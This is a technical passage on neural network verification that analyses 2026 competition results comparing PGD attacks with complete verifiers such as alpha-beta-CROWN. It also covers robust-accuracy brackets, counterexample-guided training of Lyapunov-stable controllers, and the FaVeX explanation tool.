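A query can end in four ways: an attack finds a violation, a bounding pass without splits proves the property, branch and bound settles the query in either direction, or time runs out. The benefit of combining the two searches depends on how often each outcome occurs and how long it takes. The earlier cost model used invented values for some of these quantities, but the 2026 competition provides measured ones.

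### Shares in the 2026 competition

One entrant makes the count possible. SuperSimple, written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University as a baseline, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation. It never splits the problem. The difference between its results and those of alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner, gives a rough measure of what the more expensive stages add. Ladner and colleagues give the counts for the 3,373 queries in the regular track:

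| Stage | Violations found | Properties proved | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (SuperSimple) | 1,007 | – | 29.9% |
| Bounding without splits (SuperSimple) | – | 544 | 16.1% |
| Added by alpha-beta-CROWN | 175 | 1,438 | 47.8% |
| Not settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | – | – | 6.2% |

PGD alone found 85% as many violations as alpha-beta-CROWN, while bounding without splits produced only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack can therefore handle most of the falsification, but most proofs need a stronger verifier.

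The comparison probably understates what PGD can do. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and settled no queries on eight of the 24 benchmarks. Those eight contain 95 of the violations that alpha-beta-CROWN found, and some were easy to find. In a benchmark about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, for example, alpha-beta-CROWN typically found a violation in less than half a second. SuperSimple may have been unable to run some of these networks in time.

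On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,087. Of the 80 extra violations, 45 are in SoundnessBench and 16 in SAT ReLU, the two benchmarks with artificially hidden violations. Another nine are in ACAS Xu, six in a power grid benchmark, three in TinyImageNet and one in CORA.

One benchmark also dominates the totals. The sentence classifiers in safeNLP account for 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 violations. Without them, PGD's share on the remaining 15 benchmarks falls from 93% to 81%. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the total:

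| Benchmark | Queries | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: alpha-beta-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| CORA | 180 | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare (malware images) | 150 | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 |
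| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

On MalBeWare, the two low-compute stages resolve all but one query before branch and bound. On CIFAR-100, PGD finds every known violation, and every proof needs more than SuperSimple's bounds. The attack usually finds the violations, but on SoundnessBench it finds none and the complete verifier finds 45.

### Where the time goes

Violated queries usually take much less time than safe ones. On CIFAR-100, alpha-beta-CROWN found each violation in about 1 second, while most safety proofs took between 2.5 and 25 seconds. The time limit was 100 seconds.

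From these figures, we can roughly estimate the total time. The 33 violations took about 36 seconds altogether. The 127 proofs averaged about 20 seconds each, or about 42 minutes in total. The 40 unsettled queries took 67 minutes if they all ran to the time limit. The violated queries thus make up 16.5% of the benchmark but used less than 1% of the time, while the unsettled ones used about 60%.

The difference is smaller on ACAS Xu, where alpha-beta-CROWN took about 0.3 seconds to find a typical violation and between 1 and 3 seconds to complete most proofs. Starting the program can take longer than either task. Ladner and colleagues measured a startup time of 5.6 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN, which they subtract from its running time.

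A quick attack can still save time on queries that the complete verifier would settle anyway. On two queries in the benchmark of hard-to-verify image classifiers, SuperSimple found violations in 1.6 and 1.8 seconds without a graphics processor, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 38.6 and 55.7 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN may have started its attack later or used a larger one. On another query in the same benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN was faster, taking 11.8 seconds to SuperSimple's 31.1.

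### Where tools differ most

Tools differ more in how many properties they prove than in how many violations they find. Bright ranked fifth for violations with 1,022, which is 86% of alpha-beta-CROWN's total. NNV ranked fifth for proofs with 1,028, which is 52% of alpha-beta-CROWN's total. SuperSimple ranked sixth for violations and eleventh for proofs.

One exception is the unusual set of traffic-sign classifiers, whose sign function gives gradient attacks no useful gradient. On their 45 queries, Alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No other tool settled a query, and no tool proved any of these networks robust.

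The largest difference in proofs is on the vision transformers, where ACT received credit for proving all 200 queries safe, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed every query that PGD could falsify with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Testing it on transformers with planted counterexamples would help show whether the extra proofs are reliable.

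NeuralSAT was faster than the overall winner on three of the hard-to-verify queries. It produced a proof in about 14 seconds, compared with 65 to 70 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN and about 240 for Vibecheck.

In an older independent comparison, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) also concluded that no single verifier was best across networks, datasets and perturbation sizes. This held both for tools that run on ordinary processors and for tools that use graphics processors. They saw great potential in running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one for each query. They submitted the paper in January 2023, so their rankings predate the current versions of these tools, but the 2026 times support combining them.

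### How the choice of queries sets the shares

A benchmark's designers largely decide how many of its queries are violated, most simply through their choice of perturbation radius. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network is the unsafe example from the first section. It violates the property between 0.54 and 0.66, so 6% of the test inputs are violations without any perturbation. A radius of 0.05 adds the inputs within 0.05 of that interval, which are another 5%. A radius of 0.2 adds 20% instead. The network is the same in both cases, but the larger radius produces four times as many queries in which an attack must perturb the input to find a violation.

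Benchmark designers also filter queries directly. For CIFAR-100, they removed queries that basic bound propagation could prove and kept about 18% with known adversarial examples. This explains why SuperSimple proved nothing there and why alpha-beta-CROWN found violations in 16.5% of the queries. For the power-grid benchmark, they adjusted the perturbations and thresholds until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded easily, which is partly why SuperSimple found no violations there.

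In 2026, these choices made the share of violated queries vary widely between benchmarks. No tool found a violation in nn4sys, which covers networks for computer systems, or in the large image classifier VGG16. In a benchmark that tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond consistently when an input increases, all 50 queries were violated. Averages over the competition therefore do not predict the share of violated queries a user will see on a new network.

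Testing every image in a standard test set avoids some of this selection. Before choosing the 60 hard-to-verify queries, Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers labelled the image correctly in 36,694 of these 60,000 cases. Based on the published accuracies and timeouts, alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness in 69% of the correctly labelled cases, found violations in 23% and left 8% unresolved.

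Kaulen then selected a larger share of slow queries than a random sample would contain. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN left 22 of the 60 selected queries (37%) unresolved. The selected set is better for comparing strong verifiers, while the full test set shows more accurately how often a user of these classifiers would need a strong verifier.

The mix of violations and proofs also changes from year to year. In 2025, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks, Kaulen and colleagues reported 1,082 violations and 1,493 proofs for alpha-beta-CROWN. Violations fell from 42% of its settled queries that year to 37% in 2026. The new benchmarks could explain this drop even if its attack and bounding method had stayed the same.

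### The bracket on robust accuracy

Users of an image classifier often want to know its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed change. An attack and a verifier together give a range that contains this share.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, with these results:

| Result | Images | Known to be robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 150 | no |
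| Correct, but an attack changes the label | 200 | no |
| Correct and proved robust | 550 | yes |
| Correct and unresolved | 100 | unknown |

At least 550 images are robust. At most 650 can be, because the other 350 are misclassified or have a counterexample. The robust accuracy is therefore between 55% and 65%. A paper would report 65% if it used only an attack and 55% if it used only proofs.

Better attacks lower the upper limit by finding more counterexamples, and better verifiers raise the lower limit by proving more images robust. For example, finding counterexamples for 30 of the unresolved images and proving 40 others robust would narrow the range to between 59% and 62%. A longer attack that finds nothing leaves the range unchanged.

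The range is certain for these 1,000 images if the proofs are sound and the counterexamples are real, but it does not account for sampling error. For images drawn from the same source as the test set, a 95% interval for the lower limit extends down to about 52%, and one for the upper limit extends up to about 68%.

Kaulen's measurements give the following brackets. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer.

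| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy without changes | Proved robust | Upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% | 2.36 |
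| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% | 4.01 |

The first two rows show why both limits matter. The proofs give the ordinary CIFAR-10 network a lower limit almost six percentage points above the wide network's, but its upper limit is two points below. Either network could have the higher robust accuracy, because the wide one may be less robust or only harder to verify.

Closing these gaps would take a lot of computing time. The six networks had 2,994 timeouts, and at 1,000 seconds each, these unsuccessful runs alone took about 35 days. A stronger attack could help narrow the gaps, but BaB-Attack's low success rate on hard instances suggests that an attack alone would leave many of these images unresolved.

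### Training controllers with counterexamples

So far, each query has been about a finished network. When a network is still changing, the query must be repeated after every change, so it matters much more that an attack takes little compute. Researchers who train neural controllers with stability certificates face this problem.

In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a controller observes the state x of a system and chooses an action that leads to the next state, g(x). A Lyapunov function V assigns each state an energy-like value that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V(g(x)) is less than V(x) at every state except the target, the system approaches the target from any nearby starting point. The margin is therefore V(x) − V(g(x)), and a state other than the target where V does not fall is a counterexample.

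At the target itself the margin is zero, so a query that required a positive margin everywhere would always fail. One of the tutorial's examples handles this with a small tolerance. For states with two coordinates between −2 and 2, the verifier must prove that

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) < 0.000001.

This means V(g(x)) is less than 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001. As long as the system stays in the box, V falls by almost 10% per step at first and eventually drops to about 0.00001, where the 10% decrease equals the added 0.000001. The proof does not show that V reaches zero or that the system stays in the box, so a stability proof also needs a region that the system cannot leave. A common choice is the set of states where V is below some value c, provided this set lies inside the box.

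Training usually adjusts the controller and V together. A training loop for counterexample-guided synthesis, one of the approaches the tutorial covers, can work as follows.

1. Run an attack to find states where V does not fall by enough.
2. Add these states to the training set.
3. Adjust the controller and V to remove the violations at the stored states.
4. Repeat until the attack finds no more violations.
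5. Run the complete verifier. If it finds a violation, add that state and return to step 3.

Suppose training takes 1,000 rounds, an attack takes 0.1 seconds and a complete verification takes 10 minutes. Verifying after every round would take about 167 hours, while attacking after every round and verifying once at the end would take less than 12 minutes. Even if the verifier rejected the first five controllers and accepted the sixth, the total would be about an hour, plus any extra training. Each update also changes the network, so a proof about an early version would not carry over to the next one.

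In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) used fast falsification during training, then verified the finished controllers with bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

The unsafe example network shows why the attack should continue after its first violation. Suppose training can change only the output constant, now 0.2, and adjusts it until every stored input has a margin of at least 0.05. If the attack stops at x = 0.55, where the margin is −0.02, training raises the constant to 0.27. The network still violates the property at x = 0.6, where the margin is now −0.05, so it needs another round. If the attack instead continues to x = 0.6 in the first round, training raises the constant to 0.37, which removes every violation.

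The Cersyve competition benchmark shows what work remains for the final verification. Its networks combine a safety certificate with a controller and the system's dynamics, and each control task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. Of the 12 queries in 2026, six were violated and six were safe. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the safe queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12, taking about 0.2 seconds for each violation and between 1 and 3 seconds for each proof. PGD would therefore have been enough to reject the faulty certificates, but accepting the others required a stronger verifier than SuperSimple.

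The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, is about a neural controller for a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 queries covers a ring-shaped set of states on which V lies between two chosen values. The lower value is positive to exclude the target, where the margin is zero. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 rings safe and found violations in the other 12. NNV found nine violations and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any ring safe.

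### Repeated queries in verified explanations

FaVeX, the tool by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban that finds which parts of an input determine a prediction, also makes many queries about one input. The network stays the same, but the parts of the input that may vary change from query to query.

The basic procedure takes one feature at a time, such as a pixel, and checks whether the prediction can change when that feature and all the features already proved irrelevant vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, the procedure adds the feature to the irrelevant ones, called invariants. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation and keeps its original value in later queries.

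When the verifier times out on a feature, the standard method treats the timeout like a counterexample and adds the feature to the explanation. Explanations of large networks can then include most of an image only because the verifier ran out of time. FaVeX can instead put these features in a third group, the unknowns, and let them keep varying in later queries.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban demonstrate the difference on a small medical classifier with nine features and ε = 0.6. Both methods prove the first five features invariant, find a counterexample for the sixth and time out on the seventh. The standard method then keeps the seventh feature fixed, proves the eighth invariant and times out on the ninth. Its explanation therefore has three features, one with a counterexample and two with timeouts. The other method lets the seventh feature vary, and the verifier then finds counterexamples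 for both the eighth and the ninth. This explanation has four features, but only one is included because of a timeout.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so checking each one separately can take 784 queries, or more than two hours at 10 seconds per query. FaVeX saves time by testing groups of features together and using binary search when a group fails. If a group of 128 pixels is safe, one proof covers all of them. If the group fails and the verifier can resolve every query, seven halvings are enough to find a pixel at which the proof first fails.

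FaVeX also speeds up the search for proofs by reusing branches from earlier queries. To find counterexamples faster, it runs an attack in a restricted search space, and its branch and bound procedure looks for a counterexample before bounding each subproblem. Attacks contribute more here than in an ordinary robustness test because each successful one identifies a feature that matters to the prediction. Missing a violation can use up the whole time limit, and it also changes the set of inputs in every later query.

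### When the division fails

Training against an attack removes the violations that the attack can find, but others may remain. Suppose a training loop always starts PGD at x = 0 on the unsafe example network. Each run ends at x = −1, where the margin is 0.2, so the loop finds nothing to correct, however many rounds it runs. The complete verifier finds the violation at x = 0.6, and adding this input to the training set corrects the problem.

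SoundnessBench shows that the same thing can happen with stronger attacks, because a network trained against PGD can pass that attack and still contain a planted violation. Since Zhou and colleagues planted these violations, the results do not show how often ordinary training hides violations.

The loop can also fail when no violation remains. If the verifier times out, it returns neither a proof nor a state to add to the training set, and more rounds against the same attack may not make the network easier to verify. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Li and colleagues point out that alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so gradient steps can improve them just as they improve the controller.

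LSNC-ReLU was designed with a method of this kind, which combines certified training with branch and bound. Each training step takes more computation than one that uses only an attack, but the bounds can reveal regions that are still hard to prove even when PGD finds no violation there. A developer can also prove stability over a smaller region of states, which gives a weaker guarantee.
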